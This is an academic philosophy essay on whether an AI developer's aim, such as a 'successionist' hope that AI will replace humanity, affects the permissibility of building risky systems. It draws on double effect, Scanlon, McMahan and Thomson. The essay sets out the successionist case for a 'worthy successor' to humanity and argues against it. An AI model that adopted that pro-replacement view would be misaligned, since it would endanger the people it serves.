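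Nobody knows how great a risk the other benefits could justify. Suppose they justify at most a 1% chance of replacement, and no safer design would bring the same benefits. The table compares a system above this limit with one below it. This comparison leaves aside whether a small chance of harm raises the same moral question as a certain harm. As before, expected deaths are calculated on the assumption that replacement would kill everyone.

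| Chance of replacement | Expected deaths | Developer | Scanlon's view | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | Reluctant risk-taker | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| 10% | 800 million | Successionist | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| 0.1% | 8 million | Reluctant risk-taker | Permissible | Permissible |
| 0.1% | 8 million | Successionist | Permissible | Impermissible |

A 10% risk is ten times what the benefits can justify, so both views forbid both developers to build. Double effect also objects to the successionist's aim, but building would be wrong even without that objection. Someone who thinks it is wrong for him to build such a system can therefore still agree with Scanlon. At 0.1%, the risk is a tenth of the limit, so both views allow the reluctant risk-taker to build and disagree only about the successionist.

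The last row assumes a strict form of double effect, on which nobody may ever aim at such a harm. In *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Wołk (2025) argues that Scanlon refutes only a strict form, and that none of the critics Wołk considers defends it. The milder form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only a stronger justification for harm used as a means. If we extend it to ends, the successionist has a lower limit on risk than the reluctant risk-taker. He may build the 0.1% system if his limit is 0.5%, but not if it is 0.05%. The milder form differs from Scanlon's view only on risks between his limit and hers.

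The assumed limit of 1% is also very generous, since it allows 80 million expected deaths. Someone who set the limit at 0.001%, or 80,000 expected deaths, would also condemn both developers when the risk is 0.1%.

*Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect* (2012) proposes a compromise that bases permissibility on what the agent actually believes, whereas Scanlon bases it on what the agent should have known. To act permissibly, someone who uses violence in war would have to believe that his act will have certain consequences and that they can justify it. Under a similar rule for developers, a successionist who had never thought about the medicines would act impermissibly. But the successionist in the matched pair knows that the medicines are likely. If he also believes that they justify the risk, he satisfies the rule, even though he isn't building the system for their sake.

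### A worthy successor as a benefit

Successionists will object to leaving humanity's replacement out of the benefits that can justify killing. They think a "worthy successor," in Faggella's phrase, would be better than humanity, and they don't see why they must ignore the best thing their systems could do.

Philosophers disagree about what would be bad about human extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, starts from the nearly universal view that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about it would be bad. On further-loss views, it would also be bad to lose everything the future would have contained, such as later generations, science and art. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than one with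 them, although most also think killing everyone would be wrong.

The successionist could start from a further-loss view and argue that machines would prevent the loss. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. As Torres points out, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction in these senses, although we might still call it a horrible catastrophe. The possible gains are also enormous, since longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have estimated that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people.

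Suppose that replacing humanity with a successor counts as a benefit that can justify killing. Then the reluctant risk-taker could also use it to justify her 10% risk, because her system would produce the same successor, even though she dreads that outcome. The 1% limit would no longer hold either. If replacement brought about the 10^58 lives, a 0.1% chance of it would be worth 10^55 lives in expectation, against 8 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance would be a hundred times better. Safety work that made replacement less likely would make the system harder to justify. Strict double effect would still condemn the successionist, because he aims at replacement.

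The calculation also overstates the benefit of replacement. The estimate of 10^58 describes what humanity might create if it survived and spread through space. The successionist may count only how much more his successor would achieve than surviving people and their descendants, and he has to show that it would achieve more.

A contractualist would reject even the corrected calculation. The five patients in Room B already exist and will die without organs, yet they have no claim on the body of the man in Room A. Digital people who will exist only if somebody builds them can hardly have a stronger claim to replace eight billion people. A digital mind that already existed might have something like a right to defend itself against a person who was about to delete it, but that right would give it no claim against everyone else.

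The successionist could reply that the benefit he counts is the successor's good life, not anybody's death. If digital minds could flourish alongside people, that benefit would not depend on killing anyone, and Scanlon's argument about organs would not rule it out. It might then count as the medicines do, if contractualists can make sense of a benefit to someone who would otherwise never exist. But it would count equally for the reluctant risk-taker, and it would give the successionist no reason to want people gone.

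Torres, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, classes Scanlon's contractualism as an equivalence view. Finneron-Burns argues that nobody could reject a principle permitting extinction if the extinction did not damage the interests of people alive now against their will. If everyone freely decided not to have children and left the planet to machines, a contractualist would have no objection. A contractualist objects to successionists because they would impose death or disempowerment on people who have not agreed to it.

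Many pro-extinctionists would object for the same reason. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction if people stop having children but not if someone kills them. Torres notes exceptions such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged a lone actor or small group to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens. But most pro-extinctionists think it matters how humanity ends. So even if the successionist proved a world of machines would be better, he would not have shown that he may kill people to create it.

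### Whether military advantage can explain the difference

McMahan doubts that military advantage can explain why the tactical bomber may kill civilians when the terror bomber may not. Military advantage isn't good in itself, and it justifies killing only by helping to win a just war. The terror bomber can win the same war while killing the same number of people. If only the tactical raid is permissible, the reason must be that it contributes to victory by destroying a factory, which is morally neutral, while the terror raid does so by terrifying innocent people.

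To test this explanation, McMahan imagines an "eliminationist" bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums on its unjust war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a certain level. The pilot bombs an area where almost everyone supports the war, killing as many civilians as the other pilots do, and the government surrenders. His plan doesn't depend on terrifying anyone. McMahan argues that if the killing is acceptable when it accompanies a neutral step towards victory, it should still be acceptable without that step. Yet most people would condemn this raid too.

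The successionist resembles this pilot more than the terror bomber, because he wants people gone rather than frightened. Scanlon's rule for war is also of little use in judging him, since McMahan notes that military advantage justifies nothing outside war.

The argument about organs is more useful. It implies that the eliminationist raid is wrong because victory would come from the civilians' deaths, just as the five patients' recovery would come from the death of the man in Room A. In the tactical raid, the deaths do not contribute to victory. McMahan anticipates a reply like this and finds it hard to believe. He thinks people care whether a death is a means because they care whether the killer is using his victim. Without the intention, the only difference left is whether the death causes the good result or merely has the same cause.

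McMahan supports this with a pilot who bombs a factory to destroy it and also hits the hospital next door. The deaths cause so much terror that the enemy surrenders before the loss of the factory has any effect. It would be strange if this made the raid impermissible. He also mentions Victor Tadros's comparison of two falling asteroids. One diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The other throws a large man in front of the trolley, and his body stops it. Neither event seems worse.

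These examples do little to weaken Scanlon's view. His rule concerns the advantage that a raid can be expected to bring, and the pilot could expect to destroy the factory. Scanlon's principles tell people which benefits they may count when they decide what to do, and the asteroids aren't deciding anything. He needs to explain why people may not count the benefits of someone's death, and his reason is that a person's life and body are not a common resource.

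In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) uses a similar idea to defend double effect. He thinks harming someone is harder to justify when the agent directly intends to affect that person, because the agent offensively presumes that the victim is available for his own purposes. Quinn objects to this presumption in the agent's choice, whereas Scanlon objects to any principle that would let the benefit count toward justifying the act. Both would condemn an agent who needs the benefit of a death to justify what he does. They differ when he wants that benefit but his act has enough justification without it, as the successionist's does at 0.1%.

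### Whether Scanlon's exceptions are ad hoc

Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, objects to Scanlon's claim that broken morale is not a military advantage. Churchill and Arthur Harris, who directed the British bombing of German cities, saw the bombing mainly as a way to fight the war. Armies have also attacked civilians so that fleeing crowds would obstruct enemy troops. Cavanaugh suggests that the laws of war repeatedly forbid such attacks because commanders find them useful. Scanlon can't reply that low morale is an impermissible kind of advantage, because that is the point in dispute. Cavanaugh therefore thinks that excluding morale looks ad hoc.

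Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has found another gap in Scanlon's rule for war, which McMahan reports in a note. A pilot might kill civilians to terrify enemy soldiers, many of whom then desert. Mass desertion is a military advantage, so the rule seems to allow this kind of terrorism.

Both objections succeed against the rule as Scanlon wrote it. He could repair it by adding that the advantage must not come from the deaths of civilians. But then this addition, not the term "military advantage", would exclude terror bombing. His explanation would depend on people's authority over their own lives and bodies, an idea he admits he hasn't fully defended.

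According to Wołk, Lippert-Rasmussen also complains that Scanlon's explanations are less unified than double effect and depend on special rules for each case. Wołk replies that contractualism was never meant to produce one universal rule, and that a theory with such a rule oversimplifies difficult cases. This reply is too easy, because it would excuse any list of exceptions. A better reply is that the argument about organs gives a single reason for Scanlon's verdicts in the hospital, on the road and in the terror raid, and that the same reason excludes replacement as a benefit.

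Another pair of Lippert-Rasmussen's pilots challenges Scanlon's explanation of why double effect is attractive. The Altruistic Terror Bomber kills civilians only to end the war and reduce the total number of deaths, ignoring the money he would make. The Selfish Tactical Bomber destroys an ammunition factory only for the money, without caring about the civilians. On Scanlon's view, the selfish pilot's raid is permissible and the altruist's is not. Scanlon thinks people mistake a fault in the pilot's reasoning for what makes his raid wrong. If that were all they were doing, they should condemn the selfish pilot's raid too, because his reasoning is at least as faulty. Yet they seem less inclined to judge it impermissible, so something besides faulty reasoning must be affecting their judgment. It could be the pilot's aim or the lack of a justification for the terror bombing.

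Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, objects that Scanlon, like many others who discuss double effect, has little to say about people who aim at harm as an end. This objection applies more directly to the successionist. Suppose someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in the preliminary round. The story is true and will come out eventually, but he tells it just to humiliate you. Scanlon could look for a more basic reason why this is wrong, such as a rule against taking advantage of vulnerable people, but Lillehammer thinks anyone who understood what was happening would need no further reason.

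This is a good example, but building an AI system differs from humiliating someone. The remark is an act of deliberate humiliation partly because the speaker intends to humiliate. Without that intention, the speaker would have done something else, such as letting the story slip. Both developers expose people to the same risk, and the successionist needs no special intention to do so. The people he endangers may also never learn of his hopes. Still, if Lillehammer is right about the remark, aiming at harm for its own sake can make an act wrong, and Scanlon would need to explain why wanting to be rid of humanity is different.

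McMahan concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, he might not think to make intention relevant to permissibility, and that contractualist principles might leave it out. He keeps it because it explains many firm moral beliefs at once, and he sees no reason to replace a simple explanation with a collection of exceptions. This argument gives some support for condemning the successionist at 0.1%, but only for people who already share those beliefs and find that they extend to him. It does not give the people the successionist endangers a complaint that contractualists would have to recognise.

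McMahan also warns that if intention is irrelevant and nothing replaces it, we must either allow terror bombing on the same terms as tactical bombing or forbid both. Forbidding both would in practice mean pacifism, which most people can't accept because it could leave a country defenceless against an aggressor. If Scanlon's argument about organs failed, we would similarly have to either count replacement as a benefit for both developers or forbid the reluctant risk-taker to run any risk that we would forbid the successionist to run. Forbidding those risks would deprive patients of some cures, but it is easier to accept than pacifism, and many people who don't want to be replaced would choose it anyway.

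## A husband, a doctor and a pilot who act for bad reasons

Thomson's argument that intention doesn't affect permissibility relies heavily on examples of people who do something useful for a terrible reason. If they are permitted to act, then a successionist is also permitted to build his system, provided that it is safe and useful enough.

In the first case, Alfred gives his dying wife the only cure for her illness because he thinks it is poison. Thomson (1999), in *Physician-Assisted Suicide*, added a case about a doctor. A terminally ill patient in great pain desperately wants an injection that will relieve the pain and also kill him. The only available doctor has the drug, but she hates him and would give it for revenge. Thomson says that her motive shows something morally bad about her but has no bearing on whether she may give the injection. If her motive made the injection impermissible,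 the patient would have to go on suffering.

The successionist is more like this doctor than like Alfred. The doctor knows what the drug will do and wants the patient's death as an end, just as the successionist wants replacement.

### From fault to permission

Markoč reconstructs Thomson's argument as follows:

1. If intention affects permissibility, then an act done with a bad intention is impermissible because the agent is blameworthy for it.
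2. No act is impermissible because the agent is blameworthy for it.
3. So intention does not affect permissibility.

Alfred and the doctor support the second premise, since both seem blameworthy for doing something they may do. Thomson's cases of self-defence also support it. You may blow up the truck of a man who hates you and is trying to run you over. Thomson thinks you may still blow it up if the driver is not at fault because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. She also thinks that if a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above your deck, you may save yourself by moving your awning so that he falls onto the road. So when your life is at stake, an attacker's fault doesn't explain why you may kill him. She leaves open whether fault matters when you would lose something less than your life, such as your left foot.

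By the same reasoning, if people may shut down a system that has a 10% chance of replacing them, they may do so without finding out which developer built it. But the truck cases are about whether the person you act against is at fault, while Alfred's case is about whether the person acting is at fault, so the truck cases make the second premise more plausible but do not establish it.

Defenders of double effect will reject the first premise because they think the doctor's aim makes her act impermissible directly, not by making her blameworthy. Matthew Hanser objects that the second premise already assumes that intention is irrelevant, but Markoč replies that the premise could be true even if intention affected both permissibility and blame. This leaves the argument with only the judgment that Alfred and the doctor may go ahead.

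Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, denies that Thomson can condemn the doctor so severely and still permit what she does. Cavanaugh argues that just as a bad ballerina dances badly, a bad agent should act badly, because an agent is someone who performs acts. On this view, if the agent is gravely bad, so is the act. Oakley (1994) likewise objects that counting intention only against the agent cuts important conceptual links between judging agents and judging acts.

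The comparison with dancing doesn't show that the act is impermissible. We call a ballerina bad because of how she dances, but the doctor, whom we call bad because of her hatred, might give exactly the same injection as a kind doctor. Cavanaugh allows that most of us would perhaps prefer a painless death from a vengeful doctor to dying in unrelieved pain. He still thinks the killing is impermissible, but the patient's preference is hard to set aside when the patient is the person the killing is supposed to wrong.

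That preference also limits what we can conclude from the case. Alfred does his wife no harm and the doctor's patient has asked for the drug, whereas the two developers endanger people who have not agreed to it. Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues more generally that the cases Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon use to show that acting with bad intentions can be permissible contain confounding factors, and that intention can affect permissibility once we remove them.

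A better test is the "punitive bomber" that Markoč discusses, a pilot who bombs a factory because he wants to kill the civilians nearby, although the raid will also help to end the war. In an online survey of fifty people, 72% said that his act was impermissible. Markoč then surveyed another fifty, warning them not to confuse permissibility with blame or character, and 54% still said that it was impermissible. These were convenience samples, and the difference between them could easily be chance. But the answers make it harder to argue that people condemn the act only because they confuse judging it with judging the pilot.

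This pilot is a problem for defenders of double effect too. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers Quinn's view that intending harm as a means is wrong because of the agent's objectionable reasons for acting. Reibetanz points out that people can have those same reasons for doing things that the doctrine is supposed to permit. Quinn's explanation would make these acts wrong as well, so he could no longer use it to defend the doctrine's usual verdicts. A defender could reply that the doctrine permits a raid only when the pilot has acceptable reasons, but Thomson finds it very hard to believe that what the doctor may do depends on the doctor's reasons.

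### Giving the cure and giving it to kill

When Thomson asks whether Alfred may give his wife the stuff, everyone says yes. McMahan agrees, but thinks Thomson should have asked whether Alfred may give it to his wife in order to kill her. He thinks we can consistently say that Alfred may not give it with that intention, that he may give it with an acceptable one, and that he might even be required to give it if the stuff is cheap and has no better use.

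Hanser allows for such answers by distinguishing a kind of act from a particular performance of it. In his example, which Saemi (2009) takes up in *Intention and permissibility*, people may normally drive to the shops, but I act wrongly if I drive there in my neighbour's car without asking. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, uses a similar distinction to answer the objection that double effect makes permissibility depend on the agent's character.

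Thomson tries to rule out this escape by stipulating that if Alfred gives his wife the stuff, he will do so to kill her. She even joins the act to its aim with hyphens, as "give-his-wife-the-stuff-to-kill-her". Alfred will never give it for an innocent reason, so if he may not give it to kill her, it seems that morality requires him to let her die for nothing.

Suppose a successionist has built a system that is in fact perfectly safe and will cure many diseases. He thinks it has a 10% chance of replacing humanity, and he will release it only because of that chance. McMahan would say that he may release it, but not in order to replace us. Thomson would reply that this doesn't help the patients, because the successionist won't release it for any other reason.

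McMahan answers that what a person may do depends on his options, not on which of them he is willing to take. This is plausible in other cases. If a man will pull a child out of a river only if he can steal her watch, his refusal to rescue her otherwise doesn't give him permission to steal it. Similarly, the successionist knows about the cures and could release the system for their sake. His unwillingness to do so doesn't make his actual reason acceptable.

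But the thief adds a second act that hurts the child, who would be better off without it. If the successionist released the safe system to provide the cures instead, nothing would change for the patients or anyone else. McMahan's reply shows that defenders of double effect can forbid the successionist's release without forbidding release altogether, but it doesn't explain why his aim should make the difference.

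Some philosophers have tried to save double effect by asking about possible intentions instead of actual ones, so that an act is permissible if *some* agent could do it with the intention of doing good. This permits what Alfred, the vengeful doctor and the successionist with the safe system do, since a kinder person could have done the same things. *Possible Intentions and the Doctrine of Double Effect* objects that there is no reason to give possible good intentions priority over possible bad ones. The proposal also gives up the claim that the successionist's own aim affects what he may do.

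### What Alfred believes

Alfred is also wrong about what he is holding. An act may be permissible given the facts, given the evidence available to the agent, or given what the agent believes. McMahan thinks that all three senses have a place in morality, so there is no single answer to whether Alfred may give his wife the substance. Given the facts, he may, because it will cure her. If it was labelled as poison and the chemist also said it was poison, he may not give it to her on that evidence. Given his own belief that it is poison, he certainly may not.

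McMahan imagines a different husband who desperately wants to save his wife and reasonably believes that the stuff would kill her. The answers about whether he may give it to her are the same as for Alfred. So people who disagree about Alfred may be disagreeing about his mistaken belief, not his wish to kill. Thomson would say the loving husband may also give his wife the stuff, because she thinks belief, like intention, is irrelevant to permissibility.

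Markoč also distinguishes these senses. If a doctor gives a treatment she has good reason to think will help, and it unexpectedly kills the patient, she has acted impermissibly given the facts but permissibly given her evidence, and nobody should blame her. The developer whose contractor forged the safety tests is in the same position. Markoč adds that the fact-relative sense is little use to people deciding what to do, since they can't act on facts they have no way of knowing.

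The facts permit the successionist with the safe system to release it. If careful tests had shown a 10% risk, that evidence would not permit the release unless the benefits could justify such a risk. If the tests had shown that the system was safe and he refused to believe them, the evidence would permit the release, but his belief might not. The same answers would apply to a reluctant risk-taker who had the same tests and made the same mistake, unless we had already decided that aims affect permissibility. The case therefore tests, in large part, how a mistake about danger affects permissibility, although it seems to be about an evil purpose.

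The two developers in the matched pair make no such error, so we can't distinguish them by their evidence or beliefs. We can't distinguish them by the facts either, because both would have done something terrible if their systems replaced humanity, and neither would have if the systems only produced medicines.

Scanlon bases permissibility on what an agent should have known, and *Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007) describes a test that he uses to explain away the role of intention. He takes an act that seems wrong because of its aim, replaces the aim with negligence, and asks whether the act is still wrong. If you have good grounds for thinking that your neighbour is trying to kill his wife, you may not buy him poison, even if you mean no harm and just haven't thought about it. Likewise, a developer who releases a system without reading an alarming test report acts wrongly, whatever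 he hopes for. The test shows that an act can be wrong without a bad aim, but an act may also be wrong *because* of a bad aim when nobody has been negligent. The punitive bomber, whose raid has a good justification, is supposed to be an example.

Saemi takes a position between Scanlon's and Hanser's. He agrees with Thomson that Alfred acts permissibly, but thinks that a man acts impermissibly if he burns his neighbour's cornfield out of malice and unknowingly creates a firebreak that saves a nearby town. Saemi considers the true descriptions of an act under which the agent does it intentionally. If one of them describes something wrong, another must justify it. The arsonist burns the field intentionally but doesn't save the town intentionally, so saving it can't justify the fire. Alfred tries to kill his wife, but "killing his wife" is never a true description of what he does, because what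 he gives her can't kill her. Saemi compares him to a person who means to make Irish Breakfast tea but absent-mindedly spoons Darjeeling into the pot, and so is making Darjeeling the whole time.

On this view, the successionist with the safe system is like Alfred. He isn't replacing humanity, because his system can't do it. The successionist in the matched pair is a harder case. He knowingly exposes people to a 10% risk, and only the medicines could justify that, so it matters whether he produces them intentionally. Saemi rejects the distinction between intended and foreseen effects, and thinks that a tactical bomber kills civilians intentionally simply because he knows he will kill them. By that standard, a successionist who knows that his system will probably cure diseases also cures them intentionally when it does. The rule would then treat him just like the reluctant risk-taker. Saemi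 can condemn the terror bomber only because he supposes that the bomber doesn't know about any military advantage from destroying the factory. But McMahan's terror bomber may know about that advantage, and the successionist does know that his system will probably cure diseases.

### Whether people can choose their reasons

McMahan's answer about Alfred assumes that someone who may act for one reason but not for another can choose which reason to act for. Scanlon denies this. He says permissibility is about which of the available options a person may choose, and people can't choose what to see as a reason any more than they can choose what to believe.

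Scanlon's example is a woman who hates a man in mortal danger and would be happy to see him die. She saves him anyway, because his death now would give his heir, her political opponent, much more money for campaigning. A defender of double effect might say that she ought to save him for a better reason. Scanlon replies that she can't make herself see one. So either she may save him for the reason she has, or she may not save him at all, which is absurd.

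McMahan notes that nothing is wrong with her reason. People may try to limit an opponent's campaign funds by acceptable means, and saving a life is one. Defenders of double effect forbid people to act for wrongful reasons, but they don't require noble ones. Someone who refrains from theft only because he fears prison does nothing wrong. A developer who cares only about money could therefore satisfy this requirement as easily as one who loves the patients. The successionist would have to stop aiming at replacement, but his character wouldn't otherwise have to improve.

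Scanlon could still say that the successionist can't see the force of any acceptable reason. McMahan answers with a counterexample in which a man could save a woman's life with only a trivial sacrifice. He would gain nothing, not even thanks, and he doesn't care about her. The only reason he has to save her is that she will otherwise come to great harm, and he doesn't see this as a reason. Scanlon holds that every action has some aim, so if the man can't choose to see her need as a reason, he can't choose to save her. If permissibility concerns only what people can choose, it isn't impermissible for him to let her die. McMahan takes this to refute Scanlon's account of the connection between choice and permissibility.

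Heuer (2014) argues in *Intentions and the Reasons for Which We Act* that people can act intentionally without acting for a reason, because acting intentionally involves a particular kind of control over what one does. This might help Scanlon, because if she is right, perhaps the indifferent man can throw the woman a rope without seeing any reason to. But then perhaps the successionist could also press the button without doing it for the sake of replacement. Either way, his inability to care about the cures wouldn't determine what he may do.

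Scanlon does allow that people *decide* whether something is a reason, but says this differs from choosing because it lacks "free play". McMahan doesn't see why permissibility should depend on free play. When someone fails to see a reason she could have seen, we blame her for not thinking hard enough rather than conclude that she did nothing wrong. A pilot with a factory and a hospital below him can think about which reasons are acceptable and decide to fly as a tactical bomber.

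Pruss (2020), in *Reasons as construals*, finds a different fault in Scanlon's argument, which he restates as two claims. The first is that I don't choose which reasons I take myself to have. The second is that if I act rationally, I act for all the reasons I take myself to have for the act. He thinks that "reasons I take myself to have" means something different in each claim. A company director might believe that both the cures and her bonus count in favour of a training run. She can't just decide to stop believing that the bonus counts, but it doesn't follow that the bonus has to be one of her reasons for voting for the run. Markoč also rejects the argument from choice, though he shares Scanlon's conclusion.

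Some people may still be unable to act for a better reason in the time they have. W. D. Ross thought that nobody is ever obliged to act from a good motive, because motives take time to cultivate. Cavanaugh replies that Thomson's vengeful doctor had that time. She could have avoided coming to hate her patient, so she created her own dilemma, and she now acts wrongly whether she injects him or leaves him in pain. Aquinas said much the same about a man who owes alms but can give them only out of vanity. He sins whether or not he gives, though he can escape the dilemma by giving up his vanity.

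Thomson rejects such dilemmas. If I have one banana, she says, it can't be true both that I ought to give it to one person and that I ought to give it to another. Many people will be less sure, and it isn't absurd that a person's earlier wrongs should leave him with no innocent option. But the patient still needs to know whether the doctor should inject, and "she will do wrong either way" doesn't help him. A successionist whose safe system could cure thousands would be in the same dilemma. He would do wrong by releasing it for his own reason and perhaps also by keeping it from them, but it would be very odd to tell him that he should keep it.

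Cavanaugh is more lenient towards another of Thomson's doctors, who knows that she wants to relieve the patient's pain but can't tell whether she also wants to kill. Thomson thinks that double effect would forbid her to give the injection. Cavanaugh says that she may give it if she is sure of the good intention, is only unsure about the bad one, and has nobody else to take her place. Developers with mixed feelings about a world run by machines may be more like her than like the successionist. On Cavanaugh's view, they would not have to rule out a bad intention before going ahead with a project that was otherwise justified.

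The debate about choosing reasons is part of a larger dispute. In *Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act*, Heuer (2015) observes that people who think intention is irrelevant to permissibility tend to rely on doubts about double effect and don't consider whether intention could matter in some other way.

### Sending the pilot and funding the laboratory

Thomson also argues that if it would be wrong for Alfred to give his wife the stuff in order to kill her, we should be ashamed even of wanting him to give it to her. This seems ridiculous, since we should all want his wife to live.

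McMahan doesn't think we should be ashamed. If the substance were cheap, we could tell Alfred that it was a cure and that he had to give it to her, and take it from him by force if he refused. But suppose that it belongs to him and is so rare and expensive that nobody can require him to give it up. McMahan thinks we should then encourage Alfred to go ahead and let him believe that he is committing murder, even though he would be acting impermissibly. We must not act wrongly ourselves, but we have comparatively little reason to stop someone else from doing something that is wrong only because of his intention.

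*Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible* makes a similar point about a doctor who decides whether to give morphine in order to kill or to treat pain. If the law punishes her for giving it in order to kill, it punishes her own choice, not that of the person who encouraged her.

In McMahan's main example, a commander in a just war has correctly decided that destroying a military facility would justify destroying the children's hospital next to it. He has two pilots. One would fly for the right reason, but he is incompetent. The enemy would probably shoot him down, and if they didn't, he would probably miss. The other would almost certainly hit the target, but would drop the bomb only to destroy the hospital and spread terror. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him.

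McMahan does see some reasons against it. The pilot will stain his moral record. It may be worse for the people in the hospital to die as victims of a wrong than as a side effect of a justified attack. And an act done with a wrongful intention may be a worse thing to happen. But McMahan thinks the success of the mission outweighs these reasons. He would rather prevent 101 people from stumbling off a cliff than prevent a murderer from pushing 100 others off it, assuming the murderer could do no further harm. Even if the numbers of deaths were equal, he would prevent the accidents if that also saved one more person from a broken leg.

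A funder might face a similar choice between two AI laboratories that promise the same cures, when she can pay for only one. A successionist, who hopes that AI will replace humanity, runs the first, and his system has a 1% chance of doing so. A reluctant risk-taker runs the second, and her system has a 3% chance. These figures include everything that each developer will do later, though a real funder would want to know whether the successionist could be trusted to keep the risk that low. Suppose also that the benefits could justify a risk as high as 3%. Anyone who thinks they couldn't justify even 1% should tell the funder to support neither.

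If replacement would kill everyone, the expected death toll is 80 million for the successionist's laboratory and 240 million for the other. Thomson and Scanlon would readily recommend his, since on their view both developers may go ahead and his system is less dangerous. On strict double effect, the other developer may build her system but the successionist may not build his. By McMahan's reasoning about the pilots, however, the funder may still pay for the successionist's laboratory, because 160 million fewer expected deaths matter far more than keeping one man from acting on a wicked aim. The funder is answerable for her own intention, and she wants the cures. If she chose his laboratory because she shared his hopes, double effect would condemn her as well.

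The parallel is not exact, because a commander is responsible for what his pilots do and can order one of them to fly, while a funder only gives money to people who already want to build something. Some defenders of double effect may refuse to fund a project that they think its director has no right to carry out. They would have to explain why people should face three times the risk so that the funder can avoid helping him. Most would probably concede, as McMahan does.

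So a funder who chose the successionist's laboratory might think that he was permitted to build the system, or that he was not but the lower risk mattered more. If the two laboratories carried the same risk, McMahan's reasons against sending the terror bomber would lead her to choose the reluctant risk-taker. But those reasons would be weak. If the successionist could lower his risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point, there would be 80,000 fewer expected deaths, and McMahan's view of the people on the cliff suggests that she should choose him again.

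## An assassin with a poor aim and a driver in a hurry: aims when harm is only possible

The pilots, doctors and hospital staff in the classic cases usually know that somebody will die, while the two developers know only that everyone might die. Even if a killer's aim can make his act wrong when the death is certain, it may matter less when the death is unlikely.

An assassin fires at a woman from a distant roof, with a 1% chance of killing her. A driver in a hurry takes a short cut that exposes a pedestrian to the same risk. The assassin seems to do something much worse, but a 1% risk of death is far too high for an ordinary errand, so the driver also acts wrongly. The contrast is sharper if both risks fall to one in a million. People could hardly drive at all if they had to avoid risks that small, so the driver may take the short cut. But the assassin still seems to act impermissibly, even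 if he fires from so far away that he has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing her.

Defenders of double effect can say that the assassin fires in order to kill, and that distance changes only his chance of success. Ordinary murderers can't be certain they will succeed either. Barbara Fried, whom Rüger (2018) quotes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, points out that someone who holds a gun to your head and pulls the trigger is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, to harm you, since the gun might misfire or he might have forgotten to load it. If aiming to kill counts against someone with a 99% chance of succeeding, it would be odd for it to stop counting at some lower chance.

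### Prohibitions and probabilities

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a dilemma in applying an absolute prohibition on killing to risky acts. If the prohibition rules out any act that might kill someone, it rules out almost everything people do. If it rules out only acts that are certain to kill, it permits almost everything.

An obvious compromise is to apply the prohibition only when the risk is above some threshold. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object to this with a case about a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him, and you don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose you may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and there are two such skiers on two slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one,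 but the chance that at least one is innocent is almost 8%, so apparently you may not shoot both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that such prohibitions protect individuals. If each skier has his own claim not to be shot, we have no reason to add up the chances that two different people are innocent. But a threshold has another drawback, because it lets the assassin make his shot permissible by moving far enough away.

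Tenenbaum's solution is that prohibitions apply mainly to intentional acts, and that risk changes which act a person is performing. He imagines driving a truck on a short cut across farmland where children often play and he couldn't see them from the cab. He may not do this to sell his wheat, or even to deliver food to famine victims during a holiday, when more children are about. In September, when the farmers strictly keep children off the land for the harvest, he thinks he would have to take the short cut to deliver the food. On this account, we could say that the assassin is trying to kill someone from any distance, whereas the driver in September is delivering food, so we would need no threshold to tell them apart.

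The developers are harder to tell apart this way. Someone could describe the successionist as trying to replace humanity, or as releasing a system that will probably cure diseases and may replace humanity. Both descriptions are true, and choosing between them reopens the dispute about whether his aim matters.

The milder form of double effect avoids the threshold problem because it only makes intended harm harder to justify. If an intended death needed ten times the justification of a foreseen one, a 1% chance of killing on purpose would need as much justification as a 10% chance of killing as a side effect. The ratio would be the same at any probability. So someone who believes that aims matter when harm is certain has no special reason to drop that belief when harm is unlikely.

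### Giving the assassin a good reason to fire

We can also explain the assassin's wrongdoing without mentioning his aim. Anyone who puts another person at risk needs a justification, and the assassin has none. The errand does the driver a little good, which is enough to justify a tiny risk, but the shot does no good that could justify any risk.

To compare the two explanations, suppose that the noise of the shot will scare crows off a farmer's field, a benefit worth about as much as the driver's errand. The assassin knows this and doesn't care. He still seems to act wrongly, even if the chance of harming the woman is one in a million. Double effect would explain why, but so would the needless risk. He could scare the crows just as well by firing at the sky, so pointing the gun at the woman adds a risk that the benefit doesn't require. That would be wrong whatever he wanted, just as it would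 be wrong for the driver to swerve towards pedestrians on the way to the shops.

A better test uses a gun that nobody can aim. Suppose a signal cannon is bolted to a harbour wall. A boat with five people aboard is about to hit the rocks, and only the cannon can warn them in time. There is a 1% chance that a fragment from the cannon will kill a woman on the quay, who has no time to move. The harbour master may surely fire, since he would save five people at a 1% risk of killing one. But he is away, and the only person near the cannon is the assassin, who knows about the boat but will fire because of the 1% chance of killing the woman.

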